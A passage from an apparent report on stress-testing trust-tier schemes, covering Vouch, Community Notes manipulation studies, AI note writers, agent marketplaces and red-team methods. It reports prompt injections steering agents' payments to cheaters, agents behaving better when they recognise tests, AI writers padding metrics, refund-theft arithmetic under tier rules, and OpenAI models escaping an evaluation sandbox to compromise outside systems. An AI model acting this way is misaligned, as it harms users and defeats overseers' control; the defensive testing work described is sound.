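Testers can plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to add a particular word to a file, where three test agents will read it. They set up one agent to ignore the instruction, one to quote it and one to obey it. If all three lose their tier, outsiders can get agents demoted even when those agents did nothing wrong. If none does, the company may be too slow to restrict a hijacked agent.

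### Vouching for people and denouncing them

Some schemes leave promotion and demotion entirely to people. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the software company HashiCorp, released *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), a tool that lets open-source projects decide who may contribute. Its documentation explains that the effort of understanding a project and writing a change used to deter many unqualified people. AI tools now let anyone produce plausible but very poor contributions, so Hashimoto wanted projects to trust people explicitly.

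Each project keeps a text file with one username per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason can follow. The software can automatically close contributions from anyone who isn't vouched for, or only from people the project has denounced. Collaborators can change the list by commenting on an issue.

It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reported that only people with write access can vouch or denounce, so newcomers can't vouch for each other. But according to the documentation, Vouch by default also accepts these commands from people with GitHub's "triage" role, who can sort issues but not change the code. In a later release, mitchellh let projects use a separate file to list who may vouch.

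Getting vouched for is meant to be easy. In Hashimoto's own projects, people only need to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to help. Someone manipulative could do that, but Hashimoto replies that a reviewer still has to accept their code. This is a good answer if vouching only lets people submit changes. If a project also let vouched users run workflows without approval, it would recreate the weakness that researchers found at PyTorch.

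The shared lists seem riskier. A project can configure Vouch to read other projects' lists, which is intended to create a larger "web of trust", according to the documentation. But an attacker who easily gets vouched for at one project could then get into many others. If 50 projects accept each other's vouches, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular attacker, the attacker has about a 39% chance of getting into all of them.

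neilbrown (2025), in *Six degrees of separation*, had already objected to webs of trust because trust isn't transitive. You might trust one friend's opinion of restaurants and another's judgement of character, and neither is much reason to trust everyone they trust. Likewise, a project that vouches for someone's documentation has said little about their ability to write security code.

Denouncements can spread too. On a mailing list hosted by OSGeo (2026), a foundation for open-source mapping software, one participant expected Vouch to be "rife with abuse". They predicted that people would compile lists of users who had instruction files for AI agents in their projects, denounce others for their opinions, and adopt shared lists simply because the lists already existed. A spiteful denouncement in one project could then shut someone out of dozens. The worst offenders might be less affected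 because they can open new accounts, though someone would need to vouch for each new account.

Hashimoto replies that Vouch leaves policy to each project. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes him as writing, "I'm not the value police for the world." That is a fair defence of the software, but a project can't control what others do with its public list. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer described a website that collected the lists from across GitHub and gave each person a score. Vouches from popular projects counted for more, and the next step was to let Vouch use the scores to approve contributors automatically. A commenter objected that people could create many projects just to raise their scores, and suggested a ranking based on the diversity of projects. The site's creator liked the suggestion but had started with something basic because so few projects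 used Vouch.

Projects could avoid most of this by treating a denouncement from another project as a reason for a maintainer to look at the account, and a vouch from another project as only an introduction. Before they share lists, they can add a test account to one list and see which other projects admit it. They should then denounce the account, withdraw the denouncement and check how long each project takes to update. They can also test what happens when one project vouches for an account and another denounces it.

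### Appeals, resets and emergency stops

AWS doesn't describe a way to appeal a demotion, but its audit records would help with appeals because they include the agent's reasoning, the tool call, the result and the effect on trust. A company that adds an appeals process could test it with 20 demotions whose causes it already knows, half of them deserved and half caused by planted text or hostile refusals. The judges shouldn't know which demotions were deserved, and nobody should judge an appeal against their own decision. The company can then count how many undeserved demotions are upheld and how many deserved ones are reversed. Some appeals should include forged evidence, since an operator who cheated to reach T4 may well cheat again to regain it.

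A successful appeal must also correct the score. If hostile refusals have capped an agent's safety score at 50, its total is at most 90 points, one below the bottom of T4. An administrator could put it back in T4, but the scoring engine may demote it again after its next action unless someone removes those refusals from the rejection rate. Testers should restore an agent and let it run through at least one full window.

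Resetting an agent to the last version that passed the delivery gate, as AWS does when safety falls below the floor, may change nothing, because the agent is normally running that version already. A reset could help if someone had altered the agent without going through the gate, but not if the cause was a planted instruction in the agent's memory or in a complaint that it will read again. Testers should plant a harmless instruction, trigger a reset and see whether the agent encounters the instruction again.

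AWS's emergency stop typically takes effect within seconds, but finding someone with the authority to use it may take far longer. If 20 hijacked refund agents each pay out $50 a minute, a ten-second technical delay costs about $170, while a fifteen-minute search for the right manager costs $15,000. The drill should therefore begin with an unexpected alarm, preferably at night. It should end only when the last agent has stopped acting, because helpers with their own credentials might keep going if their calls don't pass through the gateway.

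The stop can also cause harm. If it interrupts an agent that has paid a refund but not yet recorded the payment, the agent could pay the customer again when it resumes. Testers should stop agents halfway through several kinds of job, restart them and look for duplicate or missing steps. They should also try to trigger and lift the stop from accounts that shouldn't be able to do either, because a rival who can trigger it could stop every agent in the company without having to get them demoted one at a time.

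## Simulations, laboratory experiments and the cost of an attack

Staff who play attackers in a drill know the company, want to keep their jobs and stop when the drill ends. Strangers with something to gain may behave quite differently, and the company can't observe them before release. It can still learn something about them by adding simulated attackers to records of real behaviour, paying people to use a simplified version of the feature, or running software agents in a copy of it.

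Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, is an example of what the first approach can achieve. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate those notes. People can write notes only after their ratings of other notes have matched the final outcomes often enough. AI writers, which X first admitted in September 2025, have to pass an automated test before they can write notes. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so researchers can attack a copy without touching the live system.

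### How Community Notes scores a note

X doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. The note needs support from people who usually disagree. To measure this, the scoring algorithm models each rating as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that user u gives note n: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The average tendency to rate notes as helpful is μ, and i_u is how much more generous than average the user is. The terms f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm estimates from which users tend to agree with each other. In practice, the scale mostly follows political orientation. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X normally publishes a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

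If μ and i_u are both 0.17, which is typical, a note with i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0 has a predicted rating of 0.79 from a user of any politics. A more partisan note, with i_n = 0.10 and f_n = 0.8, has a predicted rating of 0.84 from a user at +0.5 but only 0.04 from a user at −0.5. If 90% of the second note's raters were at +0.5 and the rest at −0.5, its average would be 0.76, nearly as high as the first note's, but X would still publish only the first.

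For a single note, the calculation is like plotting each rating against the rater's viewpoint and fitting a straight line through the points. The slope is f_n, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is i_n. The algorithm also penalises large values, so a few ratings can't easily produce an extreme score.

### Making accounts look as if they disagree

In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues from Stanford and X tested whether coordinated accounts could fake this kind of agreement. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the first author was an intern there.

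Their threat model is an attacker who controls several accounts and wants X to publish a particular note. The attacker can rate any note, and can study the public code and ratings, which X releases after 48 hours. The attacker can't hack X or see the algorithm's current estimates directly, but can reconstruct them from the published data.

The algorithm is vulnerable because it infers a user's viewpoint entirely from their past ratings, and users choose what to rate. In the first phase of the attack, the accounts build rating histories that place them across the spectrum of viewpoints. In the second, they all support the same note, which then appears to have broad support. The early ratings can be harmless, much as a seller can build trust by selling SIM cards honestly before cheating buyers of phones. The attack doesn't need a majority, because a few raters who appear diverse can count for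 more than many similar ones.

To test the first phase, the researchers simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The target positions ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the accounts ended up spread from about −0.4 to 0.4.

For the second phase, they used all the public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They took notes less than two weeks old, since X locks the status of older ones, and repeatedly added whichever rating would raise a note's score the most. The number of ratings needed to pass 0.40 was the note's "manipulation resistance score". This table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten:

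| Notes that started with a score below | Using viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Using viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's main result is that an attacker could move up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, assuming the attacker can place accounts anywhere from −1 to 1. With the range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. The study doesn't estimate how many notes anyone has moved in practice.

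The attack works best on notes that are already close to publication, so it seems more useful for promoting a mediocre or one-sided note than one that raters have clearly rejected. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold.

A "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose all the existing raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and rate a note 1, and then someone at −1 rates it 0. A line through those two points would reach 2 at viewpoint zero. The penalty on large values keeps the real score far below that, but the score can still go up. This flaw follows from the formula, so testers could find it without any real users.

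### From $30 to $3,000

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

The one-off cost of analysing the public data, c_m, is set to zero because free services cover it. The attacker needs n_v ratings, and must have n_a accounts for each rating that counts. Keeping an account costs c_a, about $3 a month for a prepaid phone number, because X requires a verified number. Casting a rating costs c_v, about $0.05 for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

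For ten ratings, with one account for each:

C = 0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

Nearly all of this is the cost of the accounts, so the best defence is probably to make the attacker need more of them. Suppose only a random 1% of accounts could affect each note's score. The attacker would need about 100 accounts for each rating that counts, so n_a = 100:

C = 0 + 10 × 100 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $3,000.50

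Even with 1,000 accounts, the attacker would have only about a 54% chance of getting at least ten into the sample. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker would need roughly 1,570 accounts, which would cost about $4,700.

The formula leaves out the first phase, in which each simulated account cast 100 ratings to establish its viewpoint. At $0.05 each, these ratings add $50 to the $30.50 attack and $5,000 to the $3,000 one, though automation could make them almost free. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. If the attacker had to pay for ten phone numbers for all six months, the accounts would cost $180 instead of $30.

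However, the attacker can reuse accounts. Ten accounts that each rated 20 target notes in a month would cost $30 to keep and $10 to operate, or $2 per note. A company that copies this model should therefore calculate the cost of a whole campaign as well as that of one success. It should also vary the assumptions, since a defence that looks adequate at $3 per account may fail if accounts sell for 30 cents.

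### The fix and the safeguards outside the test

X deployed a version of the sampling defence before the study came out. Contributors can still rate whatever they like, but X also calculates a second score using only the ratings it requested, for example through notifications. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. The 1% rate is only an illustration, so $3,000 isn't an estimate of what an attack on the current system would cost.

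The study tested only the core scoring formula. The live system had several other safeguards, which might have stopped some of the simulated attacks:

- *Correlated rater detection* looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It is the safeguard best suited to this attack, especially if the attacker reuses accounts.
- The *rater engagement* check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. It would matter mainly in a large campaign.
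- *Net helpful minimums* require at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The attack provides these anyway, so this adds little to the cost.

X also uses the reasons raters give, such as poor sources, to hold back some notes. Publishing a note attracts more ratings, so genuine contributors may quickly reverse a manipulated result. The test did not model this reaction. Some of its other simplifications made the defence look stronger, since a better search might have found attacks that needed fewer ratings.

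Testing the core formula by itself is useful because it shows how much the system depends on its other safeguards. A team should then add the safeguards one at a time and let the simulated attacker adapt to each. Otherwise, the team won't learn how much it costs to beat the complete system or which safeguards are worth keeping.

The test also came very late. The pilot began in January 2021 and the system has been available worldwide since 2022, but this study used data from January 2025 and appeared in 2026. X couldn't have obtained the 10.7% figure before launch, because it depends on real ratings. But X could have found the problem with "not helpful" ratings from the algorithm's design alone, and tried the two-phase attack on ratings from the pilot. Publishing the code and data helped outsiders find the weakness, but it would have helped an attacker just as much during those years.

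### How many hostile raters it takes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated the raters and notes as well as the attackers. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with a pattern of activity that matched X's. Because the researchers set how helpful each note really was, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Doing this with real notes would require someone to check them independently.

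Some simulated raters were hostile and tried to stop X from publishing helpful notes. When about 12% of raters consistently targeted every helpful note, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When hostile raters targeted only notes with a particular slant, it took about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and other notes were largely unaffected.

The share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, and was lower when honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side. Even with no hostile raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes under baseline conditions.

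The collapse was sudden because of a filter that removes raters who disagree too often with the final outcomes. The filter worked well while hostile raters were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings looked accurate and the filter stopped removing them. A tier scheme that scores reviewers by how often they agree with each other could fail in the same way. Testers should increase the share of hostile reviewers in small steps, since a system that passes a test with 5% might still break at 12%.

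Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten well-placed ratings could change the status of one note, whereas Truong and colleagues found that suppressing a whole class of notes took up to a fifth of all raters. The second attack needs more raters because it has to affect thousands of notes and its raters never try to look like people with different views, while the first attacker chooses a vulnerable note and prepares accounts for it.

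The data that Truong and colleagues used as their model included 1,153,498 raters. An attacker who had to create accounts equal to 5–20% of that number would need roughly 58,000 to 231,000, which would cost $173,000 to $692,000 a month at $3 each. The true cost could be much lower, because many of those raters are inactive and a campaign might need to dominate only one topic or language. It could be zero if the hostile raters are real people who already dislike the notes.

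Neither study can replace the other. For a tier scheme, the equivalent questions would be how little it would take to get one undeserving agent promoted, and how many dishonest reviewers it would take to make promotions in general uninformative.

### How AI writers earn more freedom

X's rules for AI writers are a form of graduated autonomy. When X announced the pilot in 2025, it said that AI writers would have to earn the ability to write notes and could lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X, explains the details.

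A new AI writer submits practice notes, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must not look abusive. A model also predicts whether raters would find each note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom twentieth.

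Read literally, this would admit a writer with 15 good notes, 15 very poor ones and 20 in between. None of the checks directly tests whether a note is true, so a false claim in neutral language with a working link might pass. The model is also public, and AI writers can use it to evaluate a note before submitting it. These weaknesses may be acceptable because a new writer who passes can propose only ten notes a day, and people still decide which ones X publishes.

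After that, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate over 14 days:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

Notes with too few ratings to judge don't count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write the maximum of 500. A good record also gives a writer access to larger feeds of posts and, at the highest level, to live ratings of its own notes.

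Live ratings could help a writer protect its record. Suppose that, of 100 notes, raters find 15 helpful and 9 not helpful, and leave 76 undecided. The hit rate is 6%. If the writer sees the bad ratings arriving and deletes those nine notes before they become "not helpful", its hit rate appears to rise to 15%, even though deleted notes still count towards the total. X encourages such deletions because they save raters' time, and they may well be good for the system. But two equally accurate writers can have different hit rates if only one of them can see bad ratings arriving.

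AI note writers had a good early record. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers September 2025 to 23 March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Their monthly output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Share published, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
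| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |

Performance varied between AI writers. Two had only 31.6% and 46.2% of their decided notes published, far below the human average, although both had passed the entry test. R Street recommends suspending writers that consistently underperform. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes, given in about half of their "not helpful" ratings, was that the post didn't need a note.

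AI writers might look better partly because they choose easier posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) controls for this by comparing 1,614 notes that its AI writer published over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still received significantly higher helpfulness scores.

These results show how AI writers performed when their operators were apparently trying to write good notes. They are little help in predicting what would happen if an operator earned a limit of 500 notes a day and then used it to push a consistent political slant. R Street mentions this risk and notes that the public data didn't show who ran the accounts.

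DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that in September 2026 six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all the notes rated helpful. Miller and colleagues say that these accounts face the same entry test and limits as everyone else's. But X can use its own models and data for free, whereas outsiders have to pay. A simulation with dozens of equally matched writers would not have shown this concentration, so testers should include some runs in which one participant has far more money than the rest, or also writes the rules.

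### Testing eBay's feedback rules in a laboratory

A simulation needs assumptions about how people respond to a rule. Economists sometimes avoid these assumptions by having real people play a simplified version of a market, with real money at stake. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind for eBay.

At the time, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and each could see the other's rating before giving their own. A buyer who complained about a bad seller therefore risked a bad rating in return. Many dissatisfied buyers kept quiet, which made sellers look better than they were.

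The researchers compared three sets of rules. In each, participants bid for goods, the winning buyer paid, and the seller then decided what quality to deliver. The baseline copied eBay's existing feedback system. The second version was blind, so neither side saw the other's rating until both had submitted one or the rating period had ended. The third kept the open ratings but also let buyers give a separate, more detailed rating of the seller, which the seller couldn't answer.

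Both alternatives made ratings more informative, so sellers delivered better quality and trade became more efficient. However, people left feedback less often in the blind system. They had rated others under the old system partly to get a good rating back, and hiding the ratings weakened that motive.

eBay adopted the one-sided approach. In 2007 it introduced detailed seller ratings, in which buyers anonymously gave one to five stars for things like the accuracy of the description and the speed of shipping. In 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral feedback for buyers.

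The experiment was particularly useful because it measured a remedy's side effects. People left fewer ratings when the ratings were blind, which a team that only calculated the benefits might not have expected. The experiment also let the researchers compare rules under identical conditions, which would have been difficult on a live site, where one user's feedback affects the next user's choices.

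A tier scheme has similar problems with retaliation when operators can see which reviewer rejected their agent's proposals and also review that person's agent. A company could test this by paying people to play both roles for an afternoon, hiding the decisions in half of the groups. Participants should earn money when their own agent is promoted and lose some when a bad agent causes damage, so that they are really tempted to trade favours.

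If 30% of participants in such an experiment reject bad proposals under one rule and 50% do under the other, the company needs about 90 people per rule for a good chance of detecting the difference. It may need more if people play in groups, because group members influence each other and their decisions aren't independent.

Laboratory participants also have little at stake, and they usually can't open a second account, bribe a stranger or spend six months planning. Laboratory experiments are much better for learning how ordinary users respond to a rule than what a professional criminal would do.

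### Markets full of AI agents

AI agents can play many more rounds than people, and in some markets they will be the actual users. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. Because the customers' preferences and the businesses' prices are invented, the researchers can calculate how good each purchase was.

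The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This would be a serious problem for a market with trust tiers, because businesses have little reason to earn a higher tier if customers' agents accept the first offer.

The researchers also had some businesses cheat, using tactics that ranged from false credentials and invented popularity to prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, but prompt injections led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses. These models are now old, so a company would have to repeat the test with the ones its customers use. It should also repeat it whenever a popular model changes, because many customers may rely on the same model and make the same mistake at once.

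A company could use a market like this to test a trust badge. It would have a dishonest agent falsely claim to be at T4, then count how many buyers check the claim against the official record. If most don't, making the real T4 harder to earn won't protect those buyers.

### Letting software look for the exploit

In Magentic Marketplace, the researchers chose the dishonest tactics, but a learning agent can look for its own. It tries many sequences of actions, gets a reward when one succeeds, and gradually favours the successful ones.

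In the simulated economy of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a second learning system adjusted their taxes. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their average tax rate. Nobody had programmed them to avoid tax, but they found this weakness because their reward was what they had left after paying it.

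A tier scheme suits this method because its rules are precise. Under the AWS formula, unless the safety floor prevents it, a refund agent can pay 4 false claims of $500 in every 50 actions, stealing $2,000, and stay in T4. The same agent could stay in T3 with 14 false claims, and would steal $2,800 if T3 allows refunds of up to $200. A tester who concentrated on protecting the top tier could easily miss that more can be stolen in the lower one, but a learning agent rewarded for stolen money would have an incentive to find it.

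If the search finds nothing, the scheme may be sound, or the search may be bad. Testers can check the search by first running it on a version with a known flaw, such as the one above. If it misses that flaw, its failure to find others is very little evidence that the scheme is sound. Testers should also let the search use the actions that real attackers have, including registering new agents, waiting and working with a reviewer, because an agent that can only choose refunds will never discover that it is cheaper to start again under another name.

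A learning agent may exploit a flaw in the simulation rather than in the rules being tested. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them over the hiders' walls, which the researchers hadn't realised their simulated physics allowed. Similarly, a simulated refund agent might profit because a programmer forgot to subtract refunds from the shop's balance. Testers therefore have to repeat each exploit on a copy of the real system, with dummy money, before redesigning the scheme in response.

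Giving every simulation run the same length can also make the results misleading. If every run stops after 1,000 actions, the agent learns to steal as much as possible just before the end, when a ban no longer matters. That is realistic for someone who plans to disappear, but not for a business that hopes to cheat quietly for years. Ending runs at random times would show how much the result depends on the fixed length.

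### How closely simulated attackers resemble real ones

Two simulations of the same system can produce completely different results because they model different attackers. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a scoring model that also estimates how reliable each rater is. To test it, the researchers corrupted the ratings of up to 100,000 of 172,780 active raters, or 58%. A third of the corrupted raters voted by ideology, a third voted at random and a third rated everything helpful. The model still gave a randomly chosen honest rater a higher reliability than a randomly chosen corrupted one at least 95% of the time.

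In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, 12% of raters were enough to break X's algorithm. The new model may well be better, but it faced random and lazy raters, who are much easier to handle than people who deliberately vote against helpful notes. The 95% also measures how well the model sorts raters, not how many notes it gets right. A fair comparison would run both algorithms against the same attackers.

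Real campaigns on Community Notes don't look much like any of these simulations. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. After X published a note on one of its false claims, the channel asked subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The researchers found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and another.

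The appeal may not have brought the note down, but it cost almost nothing. If only one subscriber in 10,000 was an eligible contributor and responded, the channel got 16 ratings without buying any phone numbers. A cost model based on fake accounts would greatly overestimate the price of this attack. These raters would also have had genuine histories. Removing a note can be easier than promoting one, because an attacker may only need one side to stop agreeing, while promotion requires apparent support from both.

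Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the programme. A coordinated effort appears to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. This is closer to the coordinated rating that Truong and colleagues simulated, since it targeted notes that affected one side. But it concentrated on a small set of tweets, so it probably needed far fewer than 5–20% of all raters.

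Real incidents can improve a simulation. A team could have simulated attackers submit the same number of ratings, with the same timing, as in the Telegram case, then check whether the simulated note loses its status. If it doesn't, the simulation is probably missing something, such as how quickly followers respond.

A company with a new tier scheme has no incidents of its own, but it can use incidents from elsewhere. For example, it could turn Jia Tan's contributions to xz into a simulated record, continue the simulation past the promotion, add one malicious change, and see whether any remaining check would stop it.

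## Live trials and the decision to release

Once a tier scheme works, a team can try it on real staff and traffic, and eventually on real users. These trials can show what a simulation can't, such as whether a tired reviewer notices a bad refund. They also cost more and can cause harm, so it makes sense to start with the ones that involve the fewest outsiders.

### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, people play attackers against a working copy of the feature while everyone else does their normal job. The company gives the attackers a goal, such as getting an undeserving agent to T3. It also decides what they start with (perhaps only an email address, perhaps a reviewer's login), how long they have and what they mustn't touch.

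According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers before releasing GPT-4o. The testers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and could try various versions of the model over several months. Testers of a tier scheme probably need to vary more in their jobs than in their languages, since someone from finance, for example, may know which refunds nobody reviews. Majumdar and colleagues recommend including nontechnical staff and note that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

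These exercises are good at finding attacks that cross several parts of a scheme. For example, a tester might talk a reviewer into approving one odd refund, then cite that approval when appealing a demotion. The exercises also show how long an attack takes, which can replace a guess when estimating the effort an attacker needs. Testers should record their failures too, because an attack that worked on the fortieth attempt took more effort than the successful attempt alone would suggest.

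Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 may be about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss flaws that are hard to find.

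Even a good exercise misses attacks that need months of patience or a real desire to steal.

### Paid bug reports

A company can also pay outsiders to report flaws, as GitHub did when it gave Khan $20,000. The company has to publish what they may attack, provide somewhere safe to do it, set the rewards and promise not to sue people who follow the rules. In return, it gets skills its own staff may lack and pays only for results.

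Paying only for results can also discourage researchers. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a way to reach T4 without deserving it. A researcher expects the search to take 40 hours, worth $4,000, and to have a 5% chance of success. The expected reward is $250, so the researcher will probably work on something else. A company that receives no reports can't tell whether its scheme is sound or its rewards are too low. It could pay a few researchers for their time and add a bonus for each flaw they find.

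The terms also need to cover flaws in the rules. If an agent reaches T4 by listing folders, the software has worked as designed, and a programme that covers only software faults might reject the report. Few researchers will spend months building an agent's record, so the company should give them test agents already at T3.

### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the feature makes decisions on live traffic, but they have no effect. Suppose people at a company currently approve every change an agent makes to a file. The new feature records which changes it would have let through without approval, while people still approve every change. GitHub's "evaluate" mode for workflow rules works like this.

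After a month, the company can see how many agents would have reached each tier and how often harmless text would have demoted an agent. It can also look for changes that a person stopped but the scheme would have allowed.

If the scheme would have let 3,000 changes through and reviewers objected to none, the earlier formula for clean records gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of bad changes. But this assumes that reviewers catch every bad change. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, the bound rises to about 0.7%, or 22 bad changes in 3,000. Someone should therefore check a random sample very carefully.

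Shadow mode is a poor test of cheating, because nobody has a reason to cheat a score that has no effect. An operator who would pick easy tasks to win a promotion will probably keep assigning ordinary ones. Shadow mode also can't show what an agent would do with permissions it never receives.

Replaying old records is a cheaper alternative to a live trial. Before employees use a new model for real work, OpenAI replays records of past sessions with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A company could similarly run a new promotion rule over last year's logs in an afternoon, although the operators in those logs can't react to it.

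### Staged release

A *staged release* opens the feature to a small group, or a small share of traffic, before opening it to everyone. The company has to decide who goes first, how long each stage lasts, what would stop the next stage and how to revoke permissions. This is the first trial in which promotions are worth something to ordinary operators, so it can show whether those operators start choosing easier work for their agents.

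A small first stage limits the damage but may not include any attackers. If one operator in 1,000 is dishonest, there is a 95% chance that a first stage of 50 operators contains none. The company would need about 3,000 operators for a 95% chance of including at least one. Volunteers may also be more honest than average, and a criminal who does get in may wait for the full release before attacking. The company could place a few hired attackers among the first users without telling the staff who monitor the trial.

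Each stage also has to last long enough. If an agent needs a month to reach T4 and the finance team can take another month to discover a bad refund, a two-week stage will end before any agent reaches T4, and even after a one-month stage the company would know almost nothing about how agents behave at T4.

Another option is to let everyone in but open only the lower tiers, T1 and T2, at first. This tests those tiers on a realistic population, though patient attackers will wait for the higher ones.

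Many companies would naturally start live trials with their own employees. OpenAI does this with new models, but at that stage a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. A company trying a tier scheme on its own staff should first check whether employees' agents can reach more valuable things than customers' agents can.

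### Attackers who adapt and agents that notice

A fixed set of tests, like the trial tasks in AWS's delivery gate, makes it easy to compare this month's agent with last month's, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can withstand a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt to plant an instruction has an independent 1% chance of working. Ten test attempts will probably all fail, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so testers should be free to change their approach and should attack again after each fix.

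Developers adapt to fixed tests too, often without meaning to cheat, because they fix whatever the tests reveal. The company can measure this effect by keeping some cases secret. If an agent passes 98% of the familiar cases but 80% of the secret ones, the familiar cases are no longer a good measure of how it handles new ones.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring, and adversarial audits. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its isolated research environments.

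An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would on real tasks. To check whether its tests are recognisable, a company can mix 100 of them with 100 real tasks and ask a model to label each one as test or real. Guessing would get about half right. If the model gets more than about 57% right, the tests probably contain a clue, such as customer names that are all unusually tidy. Building tests from real past tasks, with private details changed, should make them harder to recognise.

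Reviewers notice tests too. If they know the security drill is in March, they will read proposals more carefully that month. Planting a few bad proposals throughout the year gives a better estimate of how carefully they normally read.

### How independent the testers are

A company's own testers know the system best, but they may report to the manager who wants to launch it. Outside testers have less to fear from that manager, though the company still controls what they can see.

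In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. The pilot's protocols cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

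Outside testers can still be valuable. METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in monitoring OpenAI already used. OpenAI has widened its monitoring coverage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current system.

Before hiring testers for a tier scheme, a company should agree with them whether they can choose their own targets, interview reviewers and publish a finding that the company disputes. Testers who hope for more work have a reason to be lenient, so someone other than the launch manager should decide whether to hire them again.

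### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to test the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that nobody had told them to target.

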